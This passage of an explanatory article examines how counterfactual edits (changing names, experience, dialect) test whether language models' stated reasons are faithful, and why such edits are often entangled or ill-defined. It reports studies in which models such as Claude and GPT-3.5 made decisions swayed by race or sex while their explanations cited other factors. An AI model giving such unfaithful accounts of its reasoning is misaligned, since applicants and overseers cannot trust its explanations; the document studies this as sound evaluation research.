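# Entangled and ill-defined counterfactuals in tests of the reasons AI models give

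## What changing one factor is supposed to show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their decisions. A model that screens job applications, for example, can return a verdict on each candidate with a paragraph explaining it. That explanation can be sensible and still be wrong about why the model decided as it did. Researchers usually check by changing one factor in the input, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. If the model relied on a factor it gave as a reason, changing that factor should affect the decision.

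The logic comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were changed. The hiring version comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matched résumés under different names. All such tests assume that the experimenter can change one factor and leave the rest alone, which is often doubtful with text. A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened had something been different. It is entangled when the edit used to test it also alters other things, and ill-defined when "changing the factor" could mean several different changes with different results.

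### A rejected applicant

Suppose a company gives a model a résumé and a job description and asks whether to interview the applicant. The model answers no and explains that the applicant has limited relevant experience. A tester who doubts this explanation edits the résumé to list eight years of relevant work instead of two and asks the model again. She then goes back to the original résumé, changes only the applicant's name, and asks again.

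Both changes are counterfactual edits, which a tester makes to an input to see whether the model's output changes. The target factor is the one the tester means to change. In the first edit, it is the applicant's experience. In the second, it is usually race or sex, with the name standing in for it. Experience is also a cited factor, because the model gave it as a reason for its decision. The explanation never mentions the name.

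Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same information-technology résumé under two names, with an instruction that the company could interview only 20 of more than 200 applicants. The model accepted "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and rejected "Todd Baker (He/him)". Its stated reasons for rejecting Baker included a lack of experience at modern technology companies. The response accepting Williams, whose work was all in government and the military, mentioned much the same weakness but called her skills transferable. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which the decision flipped like this and found no reasoning that acknowledged race or sex. The Williams and Baker pair changes apparent race and sex together, so on its own it cannot separate their effects.

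The tester wants to know whether the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what drove the decision. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the reason sounds. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that nobody can check the match directly without access to a model's internal computations. They use observable influence as a proxy. If inserting something into the prompt changes the decision, it counts as influential, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

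### The effect of a factor

"Influence" here has an exact meaning. Write $W$ for the factor and $Y$ for the model's output. The effect of $W$ on $Y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(W{=}1) - Y(W{=}0)\,]$$

with everything else equal. In the running case $W$ is 1 if the applicant has long relevant experience and 0 if not, and $Y$ is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. $Y(W{=}1)$ is the decision the model would give if the applicant had long experience and the rest of the application stayed as it was; $Y(W{=}0)$ is the decision on the same application with short experience. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over the applications in the test and also over repeated runs, since a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

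In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (Candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (Candidate B). Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes but kept their ages and skills the same, it chose B 30% of the time. If $W{=}1$ means B is the woman and $Y{=}1$ means the model picks B, the effect of $W$ on $Y$ for this one question is 0.74 minus 0.30, or 44 percentage points. The model's explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of the original runs, age in 62%, and sex in none.

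Repeated runs matter because a single flipped answer may be chance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt and compare how often a behaviour appears. In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Their evaluation counts an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15.

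An average can also hide an effect. If long experience gets ten applicants an interview but keeps ten others from getting one (a model might consider them overqualified), the average effect is zero even though the factor changed the outcome in twenty cases. Matton and colleagues avoid this by scoring each question separately. They measure the distance between the model's answers before and after the edit, which is never negative, so opposite effects can't cancel out. This seems the better choice for explanations, since a rejected applicant was given a reason for her own rejection rather than for the average one.

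If a tester edits a factor the model cited and the decision stays the same, she usually infers that the model did not use the reason it gave. If she edits a factor the model never cited and the decision changes, she usually infers a hidden reason. Matton and colleagues found both patterns in one question, using a design adapted from Turpin and colleagues' 2023 work on unfaithful explanations. A rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, one asking for help with measurements and the other checking the oven, and the model had to say which man was "generally incompetent". OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a measured effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, the model often picked the man who was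 asking for help, so its earlier caution apparently depended on that mention.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) turn the hidden-reason inference into a formal definition. A factor counts as an "unverbalized bias" if editing it flips decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and if it appears among the model's stated reasons in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. In their loan-approval test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion was cited as a reason in 12.4% of the flipped cases. The definition would miss a factor that flips decisions equally often in both directions.

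If a test looks only at edits that change the decision, a model could also pass by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues therefore count all four combinations of whether an inserted word influenced the decision and whether the model mentioned it. They score the model by the correlation between influence and mention across a dataset, so a model that mentions every inserted word scores zero.

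### Why confounding is not the main problem

A familiar worry about causal claims is confounding, where the groups being compared already differ in some other way that affects the outcome. If a tester compared a model's verdicts on past applicants with long and short experience, the experienced applicants might also have better references. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving reward models, which score other models' answers during training. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a comparison of average scores will seem to show an effect of negativity even if the reward model responds only to typos.

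An experiment on a model removes this difficulty almost completely. The tester compares a résumé with an edited copy and controls every character of both. A medical researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but can never observe both outcomes in the same patient at the same time. The tester can run the same model on each version separately, so she can measure the edit's effect on the output as precisely as her budget allows.

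Which factor the edit changed remains uncertain. Cheah and colleagues insert a word into a question and reason that, because the insertion is the only controlled difference, "any change in behavior can be attributed to it". In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to be helpful. If the question says he "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that he wants to take credit. Attributing the change to the insertion is sound, and it is enough to test whether that word mattered, because the edit and the factor are the same thing. But as Matton and colleagues observe, models typically explain themselves in terms of high-level concepts such as experience or personality, and no single string of characters is an applicant's experience. Testing such a reason also requires showing that the edit changed the concept, which controlling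 the characters does not establish.

A little notation shows what can go wrong in that step. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, write $Z$ for the other attributes of a text that bear on the outcome, so that the effect of the factor becomes the average of $Y(1,Z) - Y(0,Z)$. The same $Z$ stands on both sides of the subtraction. Suppose now that the tester's edit also turns $Z$ into something slightly different, $Z'$. For a résumé that started with short experience, she has measured

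$$Y(1,Z') - Y(0,Z) = [\,Y(1,Z) - Y(0,Z)\,] + [\,Y(1,Z') - Y(1,Z)\,]$$

The first bracket is the effect she wanted to measure. The second is the effect of an off-target change, which is anything an edit alters besides the target factor. Her two runs give her only the sum of these effects. An edit that changes the target factor and other factors together is called a bundled edit, or a compound treatment in causal inference.

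Confounding and bundling can produce the same misleading number, but they need different remedies. Confounding means the groups differed before anyone intervened, which random assignment addresses. A bundled edit creates the difference itself, so randomising or repeating the test won't remove it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a hiring study, compares eight versions of each résumé that differ only in the applicant's name, and yields 982,656 responses. Its claim to attribute the variation cleanly to the name is justified. A claim about race would need an argument that the name changed nothing else of consequence, which more responses would not provide.

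Researchers who study how texts affect human readers met the problem earlier. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) noted that analysts can usually randomise only whole texts, but want to know the effects of features within them, which they cannot manipulate directly. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish the effect of one feature alone from its "natural" effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Humour in film scripts tends to come with optimism, so randomly assigning scripts to readers would not separate the effects of the two. Writing new texts for the purpose does not fully solve this. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generate their variants by adjusting a model's internal representation of one feature, and warn that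 even this is rarely "surgical".

### How factors come tied together

Matton and colleagues state the usual test's assumption that the factors are "disentangled", so that a tester can change each without affecting the others. They also acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated factors. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes the concern that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. This happens in four different ways.

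Some factors become entangled through wording. Testers often ask a second language model to write the edited version, and that model also cleans up the text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. If an edit meant to lengthen an applicant's work history also improves the prose, the model under test may be responding to the prose.

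Other factors are entangled because one signal can suggest more than one of them. A signal is a feature of the text from which a reader or a model infers a social category. Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymous résumés, using Howard and Morehouse to suggest a Black applicant and Georgetown and Emory to suggest a white one. They roughly matched the colleges for standing and region, but acknowledged that an affiliation may still convey prestige or academic focus as well as race.

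Factors can also be entangled because one causes another. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model decisions, includes simulated résumés with an explicit causal map, in which gender affects the hiring label only through other factors, such as education and work experience. A tester who changes the applicant's gender but keeps the work history fixed measures a different effect from one who lets the work history change too.

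Finally, factors can be tied by definition rather than by causation. The total experience on a résumé is the sum of the time spent in each job, so nobody can raise the total without changing the dates of at least one job.

An edit can avoid all of these ties and still produce an input that the model would never receive in use. Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate their loan-approval result with an applicant named Miguel Garcia who belongs to a Hindu organisation, and they note that their generator sometimes produces such unlikely combinations. Similarly, editing the rejected applicant's résumé could put eight years of relevant work above a graduation date from last spring, and the model's verdict might then depend more on that odd combination than on the experience.

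## When "changing the factor" can mean several different changes

A tester could increase the rejected applicant's relevant experience from two years to eight in several ways. She could extend the dates of the current job, add an earlier job at another firm, or leave the work history alone and write "eight years of relevant experience" in the summary at the top. The model might respond differently to each change. For instance, it might score the applicant higher for having a second employer and lower for spending eight years in one junior post.

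Each edit is a version of the change, a concrete way of giving the factor its new value. When versions lead to different results, the question "would more experience have got the applicant an interview?" has more than one answer, and the counterfactual is ill-defined. The tester would still have to choose among her edits even if they changed nothing except experience.

### Cholesterol, obesity and water

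The classic example, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), involves researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, without knowing that the total has two components. In the example, LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. Two patients can therefore both have medium total cholesterol when one has an 80% risk of heart disease, from high LDL and low HDL, and the other has a 10% risk, from high HDL and low LDL.

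The frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume imply a risk of about 48% across the population. A treatment that moved everyone to medium total cholesterol could cut that risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which component it left high. A randomised trial would give one number for the treatment it used, and its data would not show that another treatment with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given a different one. Spirtes and Scheines regard a single number as misleading here. They would accept the full range of possible effects, a calculation with explicit probabilities for the components, or "can't tell".

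They then change the figures so that the risk depends only on the total, and is 30% at a medium total whichever component is high. The effect on heart disease now has one value, but the effect on a different disease, which depends on HDL alone, still does not. So a change can be well defined for one outcome and ill-defined for another. In the applicant example, all three ways of adding experience might have the same effect on the model's interview decision but different effects on the salary it recommends.

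Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, made a similar argument against the many observational studies that had reported a strong effect of obesity on mortality. These studies usually measured obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by height squared. Hernán and Taubman objected that the studies never specified which interventions on BMI they were comparing. Two methods could bring a person to the same BMI but lead to different mortality. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which criticises their approach, gives exercise and liposuction as examples.

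In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) returned to the subject and asked when researchers may interpret a number as a causal effect. The question in his title has no answer until someone specifies who does what with how much water, because people die from drowning, from drinking far too much water and from having none. Hernán holds that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question for the same reason.

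The condition in dispute is called consistency. It requires that the outcome observed in someone who received a treatment is the outcome that the analysis assigns to that treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that without consistency, an analyst is comparing different treatments under the same label. When a treatment has several versions, consistency needs a further condition, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele named treatment variation irrelevance. Write $Y_i(x,k)$ for the outcome in case $i$ when version $k$ sets the factor to $x$. The condition is that

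$$Y_i(x,k) = Y_i(x,k')$$

for any two versions $k$ and $k'$. The versions may differ in any way that does not affect the outcome.

In *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined for a given outcome and population if each individual would have a unique value of the outcome under it. He also allows a unique distribution of values, which suits language models because their answers vary between runs.

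How finely to specify a version is a practical question. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* considers "starting breastfeeding", which can last for days or months, be exclusive or supplemented, and involve a bottle. Each of these could be divided further. Similarly, "stating the applicant's sex" in a prompt could mean writing "female", "woman" or "Ms." The tester can stop specifying once the remaining variation no longer changes the output.

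### What a single number averages over

If a test mixes several versions, its result is a weighted average of their effects:

$$\text{measured effect} = \sum_k p(k)\,\text{effect}(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the share of test cases that received version $k$, and the formula assumes that the tester assigned versions to cases at random. Suppose she changes applicants from male to female in three ways. Stating the sex on the application form shifts the acceptance rate by 0 percentage points, changing the pronouns in the reference letters shifts it by −2, and changing the first name shifts it by −9. If she uses each version equally often, she measures

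$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-9) \approx -3.7$$

If 80% of her edits state the sex and the other two versions make up 10% each, she measures

$$0.8(0) + 0.1(-2) + 0.1(-9) = -1.1$$

The model is the same in both tests. With other weights she could get any figure from 0 to −9, and opposite effects from different versions could cancel out, just as opposite effects on different applicants can.

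Observational studies contain such weights too, although nobody chose them. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, about 73% of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL and 27% have high HDL. A survey would therefore find heart disease in about 61% of people at the medium level, a risk that neither group has. maj-biostat's *Paper 1*, a set of online notes on Hernán and Taubman's article, makes the same point about obesity. A single estimate either depends on every way of changing BMI having the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely, or refers to an intervention that changes the causes of BMI in the proportions found among people who are not obese. Such an intervention is unlikely to be feasible.

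For a test of stated reasons, the choice of version can decide the verdict. Suppose the model's explanations never mention sex. A tester who only edits the form would find no hidden reason, while one who only edits first names would find a hidden reason worth nine points. When the question is about one particular applicant, the original text narrows the choice. If the résumé signals sex only through the name Emily, adding "male" to the form would contradict that signal without removing it, so the name itself has to change. (Names can suggest more than sex, which is a separate problem.)

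### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, thinks Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the means of changing it. A structural causal model specifies how each variable responds to the others. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) uses $do(X{=}x)$ for an idealised operation in such a model that sets $X$ to $x$ and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to $X$. Nobody has to be able to perform this operation. The effect of $do(\text{obesity}{=}x)$ on mortality depends on how the body responds to obesity, and doesn't include any separate effects of diet or exercise.

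Pearl compares obesity to air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, but people still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects a ride. He accepts that effects can depend on the means, and would write such effects with a separate operator, $do_a(X{=}x)$, where $a$ is the means. In his framework, an instruction that leaves the means open, such as "paint the wall red or blue", yields a range of values unless the analyst adds assumptions. In an earlier paper, *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, he argues that consistency is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when versions of a treatment have side effects.

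He also thinks the idealised effect is often more useful. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising but cannot simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer. That effect reflects biology, so it carries over to places where people respond differently to advertising, and it helps predict the results of many policies.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that people evaluating a policy want to know what would happen if someone really put it in place, including whatever else it would change. VanderWeele raised a related difficulty. For a town to have been warmer, its wind speed, its air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns might all have had to be different too. Pearl's answer is to hold all of these fixed and change only the temperature.

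Pearl's answer is weaker when the state itself is ambiguous. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* asks whether hypothetical weight loss would come from the waist or the hips, since evidence suggests that the consequences differ. Holding diet and exercise fixed does not settle this. Pearl grants that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. His operator gives a definite answer once there is such a list, but writing it is much of the specification that Hernán and Taubman wanted. Even the passage on cholesterol that Pearl reprints to show how scientists ordinarily talk about causes treats LDL and HDL separately.

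Some of the dispute was about feasibility. VanderWeele and his co-authors argued that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly possible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) replied in *Authors’ Reply to* that the approach leaves the notion of an intervention unclear, and asked what makes one well defined.

Someone editing a prompt can type anything, so feasibility isn't a problem, but she still has to decide what to type. Hernán's demand helps her with that more than Pearl's reply does. A person is obese however anyone describes them, but the applicant in a prompt exists only as names, pronouns, titles and other words, and $do(\text{sex}{=}\text{female})$ doesn't specify which words to change. Pearl's $do_a$ is the better notation for what she can measure, because it records the means of making the change. His original operator would fit more naturally if a model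 had one internal variable for the applicant's sex and a researcher could set it without disturbing anything else, but Feldman and colleagues' warning about internal edits suggests that this is rarely possible.

### Four ways to signal a user's race

A tester can measure whether different versions of a change have different effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts and three models: LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor about some symptoms, what starting salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or sex, and limited the models' answers to "yes", "no" or a dollar figure.

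They signalled race in four ways. Some prompts began with a memory note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone, and others with a note stating the user's race or sex outright. Others began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a Black or white American. For dialect, GPT-5 nano rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. They signalled sex in the same ways, except for dialect.

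For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a signal moved the model's average answer from its answer with no signal. They then measured how closely the lists of shifts for each signal and group correlated. If a signal affected answers only by conveying the user's race, different signals of the same race should have produced nearly identical lists. Those lists correlated at about 0.66 on average, while lists for Black and white users under the same signal correlated at about 0.98.

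Noise alone does not explain the disagreement between signals, because names from three largely separate lists produced almost the same shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. The shifts from names and stated race correlated at about 0.84, those from earlier conversations and other signals at about 0.7, and those from dialect and other signals at only 0.49.

The contrast between 0.98 and 0.66 may still understate the importance of race. Adding a memory note or a long conversation changes the prompt regardless of the race it suggests, and the lists for Black and white users share that change. Correlation also doesn't measure a difference that is the same for every question. If a model recommended $1,000 less to Black users on every question, the two lists could still correlate perfectly.

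Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the outcomes directly, dividing the average for Black users by the average for white users. The ratio was usually close to 1 when race was signalled by names or earlier conversations, but often not when it was signalled by dialect or stated outright. When LLaMA gave legal advice, Black users were less likely than white users to get a favourable answer, by an amount that depended on the signal. With GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users did better under some signals and white users did better under others.

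At least two signals gave differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, in eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models for race, and also in eight for sex. With so many prompts, though, even a very small difference can pass that test. The direction given by a single signal differed from the majority's in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit using one signal would misstate the direction about that often. The figures do show how often two competent auditors could disagree, but "misstate" is too strong, since the majority of four chosen signals is not the true effect of race, and the paper argues that no single such effect exists.

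This may be partly because models seldom inferred race from the subtler signals. The researchers showed each model the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often the model answered "Black" when the prompt signalled a Black user.

| Signal | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
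| First name (range over three name lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A model may detect more about a user's race than its answer to a direct question shows, so these rates are only a rough guide. They suggest that a test with names and a test with stated race can give different results simply because the model detected race in only one of them. Giving no signal of race was not always neutral either, since LLaMA and OLMo-2 classified nearly all of these users as white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

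OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect produced larger disparities in it than in the other models, with Black-to-white ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. So it may have been responding to the wording itself. The signals differed considerably in reading difficulty, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The dialect comparison also had a different baseline, the original question in standard English, because the researchers had no matching white dialect.

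Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found a similar dependence when models wrote freely. They asked five models to describe themselves as members of various groups, indicating the group with a name and title ("Ms. Hernandez"), a description ("a Hispanic woman") or category labels ("a person of gender 'female'"). Names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions. Researchers had used all of these forms in the 47 earlier papers they reviewed.

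### Naming the manipulation

The simplest remedy is to report the edit along with the number. A test can support the claim that "acceptance fell by nine points when we replaced male first names with female ones", but it does not by itself support the broader claim that "the model is biased against women". To support that, the tester needs to try several versions of the edit. If their effects agree to within a margin she set in advance, she can treat them as interchangeable for that outcome. If they don't, Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each result and the range. They also recommend checking beforehand how strongly each signal conveys the group and what else it conveys.

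A tester can also defend using an average if they state its weights and have a reason for them. In the worked example, −1.1 would be a sensible summary for an employer if 80% of its applications revealed sex only on the form, 10% only through pronouns, and 10% only through a name. But real applications often contain several of these signals, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

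Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, build the edit into the definition of bias. They study algorithms that score applications. Let $T$ be a procedure for editing an application, with $T(x,m)$ the male-presenting version of application $x$ and $T(x,f)$ the female-presenting version. The bias of a scoring algorithm $h$ is then

$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(T(X,m)) - h(T(X,f))\,]$$

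Because of the subscript $T$, anyone stating the bias must specify which edit it refers to. Isley and colleagues also allow $T$ to be random, so a test that uses three versions in proportions of 80, 10 and 10 is also a choice of $T$, with its weights stated explicitly.

When the algorithm is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature of the application by a fixed weight and adds the results, the definition becomes

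$$\text{bias}_T(h) = s^{\top}\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the list of weights and $s$ is the average difference between the male-presenting and female-presenting versions on each feature. The weights belong to the algorithm and $s$ depends on the edit. Two testers can therefore examine the same algorithm, make no mistakes and report different biases.

For their own $T$, Isley and colleagues used language models to change pronouns, titles, family terms such as "son", gendered job titles and single-sex organisations, and they replaced each applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country. They tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. An algorithm trained to predict those scores rated the male-presenting versions 0.67 points lower on average. That figure is the effect of all the changes together,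 and editing the pronouns alone could give a different one. The definition also lets a tester choose a weak edit and report a small bias. She has to justify her choice, preferably by showing that the signals she edited are the ones that will appear when the system is used.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used several of these remedies. In November 2026 they tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on six pain cases of their own, and most of those models on 50 clinician-written cases from the Q-Pain dataset. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex. Another gave only a name, in case models answered more cautiously when a prompt mentioned race explicitly.

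For their own cases, they used two full names per group. The Black and white names followed a well-known hiring experiment, but they picked the Hispanic and Asian names themselves, without checking what race people perceive in them. If a model didn't associate those names with the intended group, finding no difference would be weak evidence of how it treats that group. For the Q-Pain cases, they used the dataset's list of ten first names per group, drawn from demographic data, and the pronouns also signalled sex.

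None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. In the Q-Pain cases, the median gap between Black and white patients on a pain scale of 0 to 10 was 0.03 points with stated race and 0.02 with names. Almost all the severity differences in those cases were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point, so the two versions look interchangeable for severity. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since for 9 of 238 comparisons the data could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

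Counting significant results would have given a different impression. Six comparisons survived a less strict correction within a single configuration. All six used stated race and showed higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. In one of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than white men's. With names instead of stated race, the difference was nearly the same, at 0.140, but did not survive the correction.

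Using two names per group also showed that the choice of name can affect the result. In the six original cases, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients from the other seven groups 0.133 points higher on average than that of a white man called Greg Baker. The difference was only 0.010 for Todd Walsh, the other white man. If Young and Matthews had used a single white male name, they would have found either a small disadvantage for white men or almost no difference, depending on the name.

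## What else changes when a name is swapped

Greg Baker and Todd Walsh both sound like white men, so race and sex cannot explain why Gemma 3 treated them differently. The difference may be chance, but two names that suggest the same race and sex can still suggest different social classes, and one may be much more common. Names that suggest different races often differ in these ways too, so a tester who swaps Emily for Lakisha to change an applicant's race is changing several things at once. Social scientists were arguing about what such a swap changes long before anyone tried it on a language model.

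### The résumé experiment and the objection about class

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés in response to help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name, so the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average. Employers who called back reached a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the race and sex that the name suggested.

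*Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American names. The rates were about one callback for every 10 résumés and one for every 15, respectively. The gap was uniform across occupations, industries and sizes of employer. A better résumé also raised callbacks more for white names than for African-American ones.

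Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other, according to *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI decisions that reuses many of the names. These names are distinctive of one race, but parents who choose Lakisha may still differ from parents who choose Emily in income or education. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, also from 2004, the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among younger Black Americans. An employer who passed over Lakisha might therefore have been reacting partly to a guess about her class. Morla and colleagues also cite the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, who studied how people perceive such names, for the point that signals of race, status and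 familiarity occur together.

Bertrand and Mullainathan considered the objection that employers inferred class from the names and found little evidence for it. NBER's summary offers two explanations for the gap, racial prejudice and a belief that race predicts productivity. If class explained the gap, white applicants whose names suggested a poor family should also have done badly. A comparison of distinctively Black names with ordinary white ones includes few such applicants, so it cannot test this well.

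The experiment does establish that the names mattered. A tester who wants to say that race was the reason, for an employer or for a model, also has to rule out the other things the names convey. (Some philosophers and social scientists would reply that class is part of what race is, which is a separate dispute.)

### Information equivalence

The tester needs the two descriptions to be what political scientists call information equivalent, meaning that they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses studies that describe an imaginary situation to people and vary one detail. For example, calling a country "a democracy" also changes where people think it is. If they then say they would be less willing to attack it, the reason might be its supposed location rather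 than its form of government.

In symbols, let $c$ be the signal, with $c{=}1$ for Lakisha and $c{=}0$ for Emily, and let $B$ stand for everything a reader might believe about the applicant other than her race. Information equivalence requires

$$P(B \mid c{=}1) = P(B \mid c{=}0)$$

For a name swap to change only the intended trait, a reader must be as likely to guess that Lakisha's parents went to college as that Emily's did. The same must hold for age, birthplace and anything else that might affect the decision. Keeping the rest of the résumé identical does not ensure this, because the unintended change is in what the reader infers from the name.

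Stating the background facts, so that readers don't have to guess them, only partly solves the problem, according to PoliSciData's summary of the paper. Stating a detail evens out beliefs about that detail and others closely correlated with it, but leaves less correlated beliefs uneven. If a tester wrote on both résumés that the applicant had attended the same expensive private school, the gap in perceived class would probably narrow, but the names might still suggest different ages.

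Information equivalence is stricter than the tester needs. If a model infers that Lakisha grew up poor but ignores this in its decision, the inference does not distort the tester's estimate of the effect of race. The tester therefore has to find out both what the model infers from the names and whether those inferences change its decisions.

### What models infer from a name

Morla and colleagues checked what their 30 full names conveyed to four models from three companies. They used five male and five female names for each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). They showed each model one name at a time, without a résumé, and asked for the person's race, gender and socioeconomic status, and how familiar the name was. All four models gave the intended race every time. One model classified 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba,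 classified none of them that way. No model classified a white-coded name as lower status.

The same swap can therefore change much besides race for one model and much less for another, so a tester cannot check a list of names once and reuse it for every model. Human ratings cannot replace checking each model either. Ten volunteers also identified the intended race every time, and they read Black-coded names as lower status in 56% of ratings and white-coded names in none. The 56% is a rough figure because the researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, but it is far from both 93% and zero.

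The volunteers also found Black-coded names less familiar than white-coded ones, with average ratings of 3.01 and 3.95 on a scale of 1 to 5. In 95% of ratings of Hispanic-coded names, they assumed the person was foreign-born, so Morla and colleagues do not interpret any of their results for these names as an effect of race.

The researchers had expected volunteers to find white-coded names the easiest to pronounce, but the volunteers rated Black-coded names easier, with an average of 4.89 against 4.60. This mattered because the models gave their lowest scores in the hiring test to names coded as white and male. They did so in all four combinations of model and prompt in which the differences between groups survived statistical correction. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was small, at 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

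A preference for higher-status applicants would have pushed these scores in the opposite direction. The scores could instead reflect a preference for names that are easy to pronounce, since white men's names were the second hardest of the six groups. Morla and colleagues removed every name with the surname Schroeder, including the hardest, Geoffrey Schroeder, and recalculated. White men still scored lowest in three of the four combinations, and the effect grew in two, so pronunciation is probably not the whole explanation.

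The models identified race perfectly in Morla and colleagues' test, while Tonneau and colleagues found that models seldom inferred from a first name that a user was Black. Differences between the tests could explain this. Tonneau and colleagues attached first names to a question about something else, whereas Morla and colleagues showed the models only full names, with surnames chosen for their racial associations. Morla and colleagues' result shows that a model can infer race from these names when asked, but not that it does so while reading a résumé. They accept that context could change how a model reads a name.

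### Separating race from status

If a tester can find names that differ in perceived status within each race, she can separate the two effects. Suppose she has four groups of names and a model accepts applicants at these rates:

| | Higher-status name | Lower-status name |
|---|---|---|
| White-coded | 60% | 54% |
| Black-coded | 58% | 52% |

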